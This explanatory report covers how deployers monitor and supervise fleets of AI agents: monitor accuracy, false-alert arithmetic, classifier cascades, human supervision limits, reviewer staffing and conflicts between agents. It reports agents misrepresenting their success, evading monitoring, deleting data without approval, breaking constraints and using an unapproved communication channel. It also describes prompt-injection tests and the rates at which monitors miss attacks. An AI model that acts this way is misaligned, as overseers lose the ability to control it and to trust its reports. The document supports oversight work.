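Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the code it was protecting, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught.

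Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Claude succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a monitor, so one would expect fewer than one success in 720 attempts even then. The test shows little about how much the monitor adds. The difference was clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review on.

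An outside test gave much worse results for auto mode. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, says the test covered 253 actions in scenarios that varied in risk and in how much the agent could affect. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and flagged 19.8% of the others. Its rules allow some of the missed calls without consulting the classifier, but even among calls that should have reached the classifier, it missed 70.3%. A language model, with human checks, decided which actions were excessive, so some of the measured errors may reflect different definitions of "excessive".

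The same product's miss rate was 7%, 11%, 17% or 81%, depending on the test cases. A deployer therefore needs to test its monitors on its own agents' work, including cases where an agent did roughly what the user wanted but went too far.

A monitor also has to cover all the agents that could do harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that retrospective tests suggest the company's production safeguards would have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including during training and evaluation.

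### Why most alerts are false

When harmful calls are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. The following rates for the example fleet are assumptions:

- one tool call in 100,000 is harmful;
- the monitor's recall is 80%;
- its false-positive rate is 0.4%.

The fleet makes 1.8 million calls an hour, of which 18 are harmful. The monitor flags about 14 of these, along with about 7,200 harmless calls, so only about one alert in 500 is genuine.

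In general, if b is the share of calls that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are genuine is

b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Reducing the false-positive rate would help far more than raising recall. Even with 100% recall, there would still be only 18 genuine alerts among about 7,200 false ones.

Suppose the deployer adds a second stage that removes 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones. This leaves about 72 false alerts and 13 true ones an hour, so about 15% of alerts are true. Overall recall falls from 80% to 72%, and the number of missed harmful calls rises from about four an hour to five.

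The example's second stage would be hard to achieve. In auto mode, the reasoning stage removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms and keeps about 89% of the harmful calls the filter caught. If the example's second stage removed only 95% of false alerts, 360 an hour would remain. Auto mode also needs both of its own stages to reach the 0.4% that the example starts with, so the example's second stage would have to use further information, such as the history of the whole task.

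The assumed share of harmful calls is harder to check. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 past internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 responses for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval. If each response involved about 60 tool calls, and each flagged response included one severe call, the rate would be one call in 96,000. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 73 flags, gives one in 45,000. The flags are unconfirmed, and the monitor may also have missed some cases.

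*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found much more trouble in 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, and about 2% severe cases of agents evading monitoring. If 2% of sessions contained one harmful call and each session had 60 calls, one call in 3,000 would be harmful. The example fleet would then make 600 harmful calls an hour, and about one alert in 16 would be genuine instead of one in 500. This rate is probably too high for the kind of harm in the example, because not every false claim of success does serious damage.

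The false-positive rate can be much lower than 0.4% on a real platform. Anthropic's internal monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, or 0.002%. Even if every block was a mistake, the same rate would produce 38 false alerts an hour in the example fleet. But Anthropic hasn't published this monitor's recall, and a monitor that flags very little will have few false positives.

A single accuracy score can hide how many false alerts a monitor raises. If the score were recall multiplied by the share of harmless calls that a monitor does not flag, the monitor in the example would score 0.80. A monitor with the same recall but ten times the false-positive rate would score 0.77 and raise 72,000 false alerts an hour.

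Not every alert has to reach a person. If the software blocks the 7,200 harmless calls and prompts the agents to try another way, each agent loses one attempt about every four hours. The deployer can also sort alerts by severity. OpenAI's monitor gave low-severity flags to 13.62% of Astra's simulated tasks, more than 200 times as many as it flagged for severe misbehaviour. In OpenAI's internal system, only top-priority alerts page the security team. However, a monitor may flag a serious problem but rank it too low for anyone to respond in time.

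### Cascades and their cost

Running a cheap check on everything and an expensive check on whatever it flags is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which quickly rejected most parts of an image and spent its effort on the rest. If the cheap check costs c₁ per call, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share p of calls goes on to the expensive one, the average cost is

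c₁ + p × c₂

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much computing this can save. They detect attempts to get forbidden help from a model, rather than agents that overstep, but the added computing is calculated the same way. The original version added about 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation before it, which was harder to fool but increased the added computing by half, to roughly 35%.

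*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how Anthropic further reduced the compute its classifiers need. It first put a smaller classifier, which uses about a third as much compute, in front of the large one. If the small classifier sends 10% of traffic to the large one, the two together use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large one on everything. In tests, human attackers found serious weaknesses at the same rate as with the large classifier alone, but took less time on average to find one.

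Anthropic reduced the extra computing much further by using a probe for the first check. While a model processes text, it produces millions of internal numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from them whether the exchange is suspicious. It adds very little computing because the model has already produced the activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the whole system at about 1%. This agrees with the fortyfold reduction that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports, since a fortieth of 35% is about 0.9%. The share of ordinary traffic that the system refused also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%.

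In a two-stage cascade, the second check uses more compute and reviews only the calls that the first one flags. If the first check catches 93% of harmful calls and the second confirms 89% of those, the cascade catches about 83% overall. Deployers should therefore tune the first check to flag too much rather than too little, as Anthropic did with auto mode's filter.

Most deployers can't build probes, because only whoever runs the model can see its activations. They can still use fixed rules or a small language model for the first check. OpenAI runs its own models, so it can use probes too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the company combines activation classifiers with several stages of automated investigation.

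It may cost much more than 1% to monitor agents, even with a cascade. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use has a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a deployer also has to pay to store and process the records its monitors read.

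### Patterns across the fleet

Some problems show up only when a deployer looks at many agents together. Suppose the agents in the example fleet normally make a total of three requests an hour for access to the payroll database, and one hour they make 15. Each request may have a plausible reason, and only one agent in 2,000 has made one. A monitor that examines each agent separately would probably flag nothing.

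If the requests are independent and average three an hour, the chance of 15 or more in a given hour is about one in 1.5 million, or about once in 170 years. Real requests are not fully independent, because agents may share a schedule. For example, a sudden rise at the end of the month may only mean that many agents are preparing salary reports. Even so, the increase is large enough to justify finding out what the 15 agents have in common.

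The register can help explain the requests. If the tenth of the fleet running a new model version made 12 of the 15 requests, the update is the likely cause. If most of the agents that made the requests had just read the same web page, the page may contain planted instructions. If they all work for the payroll department, there may be no problem.

Fleet-wide counts can also reveal harm that no single agent causes. A hundred agents that each start 20 computing jobs may all stay within their own limits but together fill the machines that other teams need.

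A large fleet makes many kinds of request, and some will become more frequent by chance. If the deployer counts 10,000 kinds, each averaging three requests an hour, an alarm set at 15 or more in an hour will produce a false alert about once every six days, which is manageable. An alarm set at seven requests in half an hour would typically detect a real rise to 15 an hour about twice as fast, but it would produce about nine false alerts every half hour.

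The method works best for requests that are normally rare. If agents usually open a shared file 3,000 times an hour, the count will often vary by 50 or more, and an extra 12 would go unnoticed. The deployer can make small changes easier to see by counting separately for each model version, type of agent or database.

These counts can't stop the first few requests, because a pattern appears only after several agents have acted. Once it appears, the deployer can hold every further request for payroll access until someone has found the cause.

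## How many agents one person can supervise

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on whether they approve each action before it happens, watch a group of agents and step in when something looks wrong, or respond only to alerts from monitors.

Approving every action takes the most attention. If each approval takes ten seconds, one person could just keep up with six agents that each make 60 calls an hour. Watching a group of agents is less demanding because the supervisor chooses which ones to look at, but a problem may start in one they aren't watching. A person who handles only alerts can cover thousands of agents but never sees the harmful calls that the monitors miss.

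### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work alone and how much attention it then needs. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use this version:

agents per person = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

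Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the person can attend to ten others like it during those 30 minutes, and so can supervise 11 in all.

This is an upper limit, and it applies only if the robots are identical and don't depend on one another. In a mixed group, each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the person to attend to all the others. One agent that needs frequent attention can therefore make a group unmanageable. A supervisor with ten of the agents in the example spends 30 minutes on each round, so an eleventh agent that needs help every five minutes would mostly go without it.

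The formula also assumes that someone is free the moment an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time an agent spends waiting, either because the person is busy with another agent or because the person hasn't noticed the problem:

agents per person = 1 + neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)

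If agents in the example wait three minutes on average, the limit drops from 11 to six.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 participants, most of them with military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions in two half-hour sessions, an easier one with seven unexpected changes of plan and a harder one with 13. The drones flew themselves, while the participants changed routes and, in most versions of the software, gave the orders to arm and fire. Problems that a participant hadn't noticed caused 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the predicted limit by 36–67%, depending on the software.

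The participants used four versions of the software, three people to each. One version armed and fired weapons automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Participants using it still overlooked other problems, although they should have had little to do, and the predicted limit was 36% lower than without waits. Another version pointed out busy periods in the schedule and suggested changes. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and they did worst in the harder session. With so few people, these comparisons are weak evidence, but they are a reason to test any tool that advises supervisors.

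People may also misjudge how long a robot can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can, and reports that the two most common formulas overestimate how many robots people can handle. If a supervisor checks an agent every 12 minutes although it could work alone for 30, the limit in the example falls from 11 agents to five.

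Fan-out is a better guide to keeping agents productive than to keeping them safe. A robot's performance often declines gradually, so its supervisor has time to return to it, but an agent can work well for 29 minutes and then delete the wrong folder in a single call.

### Experiments on watching a group

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). One reason for the wide range is that most experiments combined monitoring with fixing problems, which can take seconds or minutes. The study therefore tested monitoring alone. Its 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated vehicles in a model of suburban Coventry and handed any that needed help to someone else.

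Participants understood the situation best with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. They could manage nine for a short time without doing much worse. With only three, they tended to micromanage and often called for unnecessary manual takeovers. So giving each supervisor fewer agents doesn't always improve oversight.

A person can direct far more machines as a group than by steering each one individually. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied US military field exercises in which one commander ran a mixed swarm of drones and ground vehicles. The commander chose a "play" for a group to carry out and could make small adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*.

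In the final exercise, which involved more than 100 vehicles, the commander wore sensors used to estimate mental workload. The estimate often exceeded the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. The commander may still have missed some vehicles in trouble. A swarm can also succeed after losing some vehicles, whereas a wrong payment by one AI agent does harm even if the other agents work correctly.

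The size of a fleet can change suddenly, especially if agents can start other agents. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour. Participants were less accurate when the number of drones rose by eight or more from one clip to the next than when it stayed the same. Changes of two or four made no clear difference to accuracy. Some participants felt relieved after a small decrease, but people still tended to report a higher workload than when the number stayed the same.

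The task was artificial, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most of this kind of monitoring. The results still suggest that a deployer should expand a fleet in steps where possible, and shouldn't expect supervisors to recover as soon as the load drops.

### Limits in air traffic control

Air traffic managers try to avoid overloading controllers. They forecast how many aircraft will enter each sector and compare that number with how many its controllers can handle. If the forecast is too high, they can divide the sector among more controllers, reroute flights, or hold aircraft on the ground.

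The number of agents one person can supervise varies with the task. Ten aircraft cruising on parallel routes need much less attention than ten climbing and descending across one another's paths. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* puts the maximum at 16 craft for simple tasks, based on models of air traffic control and remote piloting, and stresses that the number depends heavily on task complexity.

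A deployer can use the same method by limiting how many agents start when supervisors are busy. Postponing an agent is usually less disruptive than delaying a flight. The limit works only if the scheduled supervisors are actually working. At Überlingen, the controller was doing two people's work because his colleague was resting.

### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

Robotaxi companies have the most experience with supervision in which people respond only to requests for help. Futurism reports that a Waymo car contacts a remote assistant when it is unsure what to do, and can accept or reject the assistant's advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

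Other companies' ratios vary widely. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from ten a year earlier, but only three in Saudi Arabia. Its competitor Pony AI had 20. Regulation as well as technology affects these ratios. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

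These ratios don't measure how hard the staff work. Waymo's figure counts its whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging. Its cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so assistance takes at most about 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride on average, and possibly far less. US Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

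An average ratio can also fail when many vehicles need help at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left groups of Waymo cars motionless at intersections. The cars sent so many requests for help that they overwhelmed the remote assistance system, according to Thubron in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. Agents that run on the same model could cause a similar surge, for example after a faulty update.

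### Staffing the example fleet

With two stages of monitoring, the example fleet produces 85 alerts an hour, 13 of them genuine. If a supervisor needs six minutes to review each alert, every hour brings 8.5 hours of work, so at least nine people have to be on duty.

Nine would be too few in practice, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. The table assumes that they arrive at random and that review times vary around an average of six minutes. It uses the Erlang C formula, the standard formula for a queue that several people serve.

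| People on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 94% | 9.8 minutes |
| 10 | 85% | 2.1 minutes |
| 11 | 77% | 47 seconds |
| 12 | 71% | 20 seconds |
| 13 | 65% | 9 seconds |

If a monitor flagged an agent without blocking it and nine people were on duty, the agent would make about 16 more calls before anyone reached a decision. With 13 people on duty, it would make about six more calls, nearly all of them during the review.

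Adding people shortens queues and also leaves each person less busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level takes 13 people. To keep 13 on duty day and night, the deployer would need about 55 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Each of the 13 reviewers would cover about 2,300 agents. This is possible only because an agent in the example causes an alert about once every 353 hours, or roughly two weeks. Without the second monitoring stage, there would be about 7,200 alerts an hour. Reviewing them would take about 720 people working without breaks, or more than 1,000 if each were busy no more than 70% of the time.

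The result also depends on how long each review takes. If a supervisor needs 15 minutes to find out whether another team still uses a folder, the same 85 alerts an hour create more than 21 hours of work every hour. If a faulty update tripled the number of alerts to 255 an hour, 13 people working without a break at 10 reviews an hour each could review 130, so the backlog would grow by 125 every hour. The deployer should decide in advance how to handle such a backlog, for example by keeping flagged agents on hold until someone is free.

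Real fleets may need far fewer reviewers than this. On Anthropic's internal platform, only about 50 transcripts a week reach a person. Even if each took an hour to review, the work would fill little more than one full-time job. But this small number is reassuring only if the software that selects the transcripts rarely discards a serious case.

### Why reviewers miss things

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, a task meant to resemble watching a radar screen. They began to miss more jumps within the first half hour. A supervisor who watches thousands of uneventful tool calls has a similar job.

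Alerts show people when to look, but people who get frequent false alerts learn to expect nothing serious. In the example fleet, about 15% of the alerts that reach a person are genuine. That is close to the share of conflict alerts that were useful in American air traffic control, where controllers often didn't respond to the alerts.

Security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts in security operations centres receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They also report that 71% of these analysts experience burnout. A deployer that relies on tired reviewers should measure how much they miss, because the burnout rate doesn't measure this.

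People who have to approve each action often stop reading the requests. In an Anthropic experiment, only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic research published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This may be a better use of their attention, but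 it comes too late for actions that must be stopped before they happen. Frequent interruptions also don't show that people interrupt at the right moments.

### The dispute over human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, override its output, and stop it. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

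Supporters of this approach don't claim that a person can check everything. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as an activity that several people and departments can share, with support from software. Someone has to monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and the oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Under this definition, 13 people handling alerts from 30,000 agents could provide effective oversight. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each tool call either.

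Critics argue that speed and scale can make oversight ineffective in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the EU AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to agents, which are meant to work largely without people. The rules may not even apply to many agents, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. A system that helps decide university admissions counts as high-risk, but an agent that repairs sales reports probably doesn't, even if it can delete a company's data. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

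Gaube and colleagues warn that people can miss errors and introduce their own, and that oversight may sometimes not be humanly possible. They are most concerned about arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. These arrangements create an illusion of human control, and the reviewer may take the blame for a decision that nobody could have made well.

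In the example fleet, the number of harmful calls stopped depends heavily on the quality of the reviews. Of the 18 harmful calls an hour, 13 reach a person. If reviewers recognise 80% of these, they stop about ten. If they do no better than the testers who saw the dangerous command, they stop fewer than two. The second figure is probably too low, because the testers were not trained reviewers and had no alert. In both cases, the five calls that the monitors missed go ahead unseen.

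The critics are therefore right that people cannot approve every action at this scale. Their objection is less convincing for alerts, since a small team can spend several minutes on each alert if the software filters well. The deployer still has to measure whether the team makes a difference, because an organisation chart doesn't show this.

### Making human review effective

Reviewers need enough time to read each alert. If each alert takes six minutes and people should be busy no more than 70% of the time, one person can handle seven alerts an hour. If there are more alerts than reviewers can handle, the deployer should add staff, start fewer agents or improve the monitors. If it expects people to review faster instead, they will start approving without reading. Reviewers should see the high-stakes, irreversible actions first.

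They also need the right information. For the deleted folder, this would include the user's request, the exact command, the agent's earlier actions, and a list of who else had recently used the folder. The agent's own explanation shouldn't be the only evidence. Some decisions require specialist knowledge. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, an agent checks new clients for a bank, and the reviewer has to decide whether it made a defensible judgement or discriminated against someone.

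A reviewer must be able to stop the agent without first asking the team that owns it, which may be under pressure to finish the work. Managers shouldn't punish reviewers for reasonable stops that turn out to be unnecessary. They should still count these stops, because the Coventry experiment suggests that people with too little to watch may intervene too often.

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch harmful actions is to plant some. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. A deployer can insert fake alerts about harmful tool calls into the queue and record how many of the calls reviewers stop. The software must ensure that a planted call never runs, even if a reviewer approves it. The planted cases should look real, and some should be borderline. Harmless cases that look suspicious are also useful, because without them a reviewer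 who stops everything would get a perfect score.

Planting cases takes little reviewer time. The example fleet produces about 61,000 alerts in a 30-day month, so 100 planted cases would add about one alert for every 600 and take ten hours to review. If the team stops 80 of them, the true rate at which it stops such cases is probably between 71% and 87%. But 100 cases spread over 55 reviewers are fewer than two each, too few to judge any one person. Planting 20 cases for each reviewer would take 110 hours and give only a rough result for each, though that would be enough to notice someone who approves almost everything.

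If the team misses many planted cases, the deployer should first check whether the reviewers had enough time and information, since retraining won't help someone who has only 30 seconds per alert. Until the results improve, software should block the most dangerous actions outright.

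## Keeping agents from interfering with one another

Two agents can each do what their users asked and still cause a failure together. A reviewer who examines either agent alone will find nothing wrong. Aviation guards against collisions in flight planning, in air traffic control and in the cockpit. A deployer can likewise guard against conflicts between agents before they start, while they work, and when their changes take effect.

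### What agents can collide over

Agents have no airspace, but they share many other things.

| Shared resource | Example of a collision |
|---|---|
| Files | One agent edits a report while another deletes it |
| Database records | Two agents update the same balance, and the second update erases the first |
| Accounts | One agent changes a password and locks out the others |
| Budgets | Twenty agents each see that $1,000 is left, and each spends $100 |
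| Network and computing capacity | Hundreds of agents retry a failed request at once and overload the server |
| Instructions | Two agents tell a third to do opposite things |

The database collision is easy to miss because both updates go through and both agents report success. Suppose a customer's balance is $100. Two agents read it, one to add a $20 refund and the other to deduct a $30 fee. The first writes $120, and then the second overwrites it with $70. The correct balance is $90.

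### How conflicts multiply

Conflicts grow much faster than the fleet, because each new agent can conflict with all the others. If 50 agents each edit 4 random files out of 10,000, the chance that two particular agents choose a file in common is about 4 × 4 / 10,000, or 0.16%. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so one would expect about two conflicts. In general, n agents that each edit k out of F files will have about

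n(n − 1)/2 × k²/F

conflicts. With 500 agents there are 124,750 pairs and about 200 conflicts, a hundred times as many. An individual agent's chance of at least one conflict rises from 8% to 55%.

Dividing the files among teams of agents doesn't necessarily help. If the deployer splits the 500 agents into ten teams and gives each team its own 1,000 files, a tenth as many pairs of agents share files, but each of those pairs is ten times as likely to conflict, so the total number of conflicts is still about 200. The conflicts disappear only if each agent has its own files.

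Real agents don't choose files at random. If half of all edits went to the same 100 files, 50 agents would have nearly 50 conflicts instead of two.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, measured how often code changes by real agents conflict. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history. Of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. The researchers took one pair of overlapping pull requests from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two changes with Git, the standard tool for combining versions of code. Among the 716 pairs they could test, 19.8% of pairs from the same product conflicted, compared with 41.7% of pairs from different products. The second figure comes from only 115 pairs, and repositories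 where people use several products may differ in other ways.

At the lower rate, 50 agents with one open pull request each would have about 240 conflicting pairs. In 27% of the conflicts that Git reported, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted or renamed.

### Before agents start

The simplest protection is to give agents tasks that involve different files. This takes planning, and it prevents two agents from working together on the same component. It also fails to prevent many conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on 715 pairs of pull requests. In 47.3% of the conflicts, the two agents had not edited any of the same files.

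Two agents' work can conflict even when they edit different files, if they start from different versions. Suppose agent A starts on Monday and edits the price file. Someone else changes that file on Tuesday. Agent B starts from the updated version on Wednesday and edits only the invoice file. When Git combines the agents' work, B's copy includes Tuesday's change, which may conflict with A's. Xu and colleagues merged pairs in a similar way, so their rates probably include such cases. Agents can avoid some of these conflicts by updating their copies often.

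Permissions can enforce the division of work by letting each agent change only the files its task requires. Putting the limits in the agent's instructions isn't enough. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes Anthropic's engineers as writing that agents sometimes violate a system's core constraints to follow a pattern that nobody should have allowed. Under such permissions, an agent that finds a fault just outside its area has to ask someone else to fix it.

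A deployer can also give each agent its own sandbox, cut off from live systems, with a separate copy of the files. Agents in separate sandboxes can't overwrite each other's files or use up each other's disk space. But they also can't see each other's unfinished work, so two of them may do the same job. Copying also takes time. According to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026), starting one agent can involve transferring 5–10 GB of data and more than 30 seconds of setup. GitLab sells a product meant to reduce this overhead.

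Giving each agent a sandbox with its own copy of shared code postpones conflicts until someone combines the copies. Sandboxes don't help with resources that agents can't copy, such as a bank account.

### While agents work

A lock reserves a file or record for one agent while the others wait. According to a book chapter published by Abseil, a Google software project, people who share files without locks or merge tracking inevitably overwrite one another's work, but locking whole files soon proves too coarse. If ten agents each need a file for five minutes, the last one waits 45 minutes. Two agents can also wait forever if each holds a lock that the other needs. The deployer can prevent this by making all agents request locks in the same order.

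An agent that crashes may never release its lock, so the software can use a lease, which is a lock that expires unless the agent renews it. With a two-minute lease, other agents wait at most two minutes after a crash. But if the first agent only paused, it might resume and write to a file that another agent has since reserved. To prevent this, the software can number the leases and reject any write that carries an old number.

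Rate limits cap how many requests agents can make in a given time. If a server can handle 1,000 requests a minute, a limit of ten per agent protects it from 100 agents but not from 500, so the deployer also needs a limit for the whole fleet. Urgent work may then have to wait behind routine work, unless the deployer sets some capacity aside for it.

To enforce a spending cap, the software should deduct each payment from the budget in a single step that no other agent can interrupt, and only then make the payment. In the table's budget example, all 20 agents instead checked the balance before any of them paid. With the deduction made first, ten payments would succeed and the other ten would fail. If an agent reserves money it doesn't end up needing, other agents can't use that money until the software releases it.

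Agents can avoid some conflicts by sending each other messages. An approved communication channel limits which agents can write to each other, labels every message with its sender, and lets monitors read it. The recipient should treat a message as information unless the sender has authority to assign it work. These restrictions may prevent an agent from asking for useful help, but an unrestricted channel can spread mistakes and planted instructions through the fleet. Agents may also find other channels, since any file that two agents can edit can carry messages between them. OpenAI's agents communicated through an unapproved channel in July 2026.

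### When a change takes effect

Locks make agents wait even when their changes wouldn't conflict. A version check lets them all work without waiting, and tests for a conflict only when an agent tries to save a change.

In the refund example, both agents read version 7 of the customer's record. The first asks the database to set the balance to $120 if the record is still at version 7. The update succeeds, and the record becomes version 8. When the second agent asks to set the balance to $70 on the same condition, the database rejects the update. The agent then reads the new balance of $120, deducts the fee and correctly writes $90.

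When a version check fails, the agent has to repeat its work. If a record changes at random every 10 minutes on average, an agent that needs 20 minutes between reading and writing will succeed on only about one attempt in seven. Agents should therefore read a record again shortly before they change it.

A version check on one record also misses conflicts that involve several records or files. Software has many dependencies between files, so a deployer has to test the combined code. A merge queue does this automatically. It tests each change together with all the changes ahead of it before adding it to the main version, according to Trunk, a company that sells one. GitHub (2024) describes moving its own main repository to a merge queue by 2023.

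*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of how this could work with two coding agents working on the same service, which stores prices in a database.

1. Agents A and B start from the same version of the code, each in its own sandbox.
2. Agent A makes the service faster by adding a cache, a temporary copy of prices that customers have recently looked up. It also changes the existing update function to remove a price from the cache whenever that price changes. Its tests pass.
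3. Agent B adds a function that changes many prices at once, directly in the database. It doesn't know about the cache. Its tests also pass.
4. Agent A submits its change first. The queue tests it and adds it to the main version.
5. The queue combines B's change with the new main version. Git finds no conflicting lines. A test then looks up a price of $100, uses B's function to reduce it to $80, and looks it up again. The cache still returns $100, so the test fails and the queue rejects the change.
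6. Agent B receives the failed test and A's code. It makes its function clear the cache and resubmits the change, which now passes.

The queue catches the fault only because the test looks up the price both before and after the change. A test that looked it up only afterwards would pass, because the cache would still be empty.

Xu and colleagues call this a semantic conflict, meaning that the combined code runs but does the wrong thing. In a build conflict, the combined code doesn't compile at all. Git detects neither kind, so the rates Xu and colleagues measured underestimate how often conflicts occur.

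### When changes arrive faster than tests

If tests take 30 minutes and the queue tests one change at a time, it can accept 48 changes a day. It can go faster by testing unrelated changes in parallel, or by assuming agent A's change will pass and testing agent B's before A's test has finished. If A's change fails, the queue has to test B's again.

It can also test changes in batches, but one bad change makes the whole batch fail. If one change in 20 is bad, a batch of ten passes about 60% of the time.

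The programmer Steve Yegge reached this limit with about 40 agents, which made 175–250 changes a day to software that took half an hour to build. He processed the changes in batches of ten, but his queue still grew to 166. He then began adding 120–150 changes to the main version at once and having agents repair whatever broke. Danjou, in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, accepts the arithmetic but objects that the agents that wrote the changes have finished by the time a test fails. The agents making repairs then have to work out which change caused the failure and what it was meant to do. Danjou sells merge queues, but the objection is a good reason to link every change to the agent and task that produced it.

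Anthropic has the same problem on a much larger scale. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (October 2026) describes how the company replaced Git with its own system, Scion, in five months. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, or about one every three seconds. Git normally gives each user a full copy of a project's history. Scion keeps the history on servers and sends each agent only the files it needs.

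At 30,000 merges a day, about 625 other changes would arrive during a 30-minute test. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」* reports that Anthropic concluded a merge queue can't lock the whole repository at this scale. Anthropic now focuses on testing code between merging and deployment, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. The main version may be broken for a while, but the tests should keep the faults out of live systems. Scion also lets Anthropic restrict access to individual directories, and its review tool can distinguish a changed comment from a change to sensitive code.

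This approach keeps agents working, but it relies heavily on tests and quick repairs. According to a passage that Congdon quotes, Anthropic also assigns Claude agents to watch individual components, including the merge queue of its code review tool, for anything unusual. A deployer could still use a strict queue for changes that could do serious harm, such as those to payment software, and test less important changes after merging.

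Few companies need to go as far as Anthropic. Code submissions by GitLab's customers grew by 50% over the past year, while Anthropic's merges grew more than tenfold in four months.

### Whether agents can coordinate themselves

Human programmers avoid many conflicts by talking to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do the same on 652 coding tasks. Each task gave two agents different features to add to the same program. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the agents' work and tested both features.

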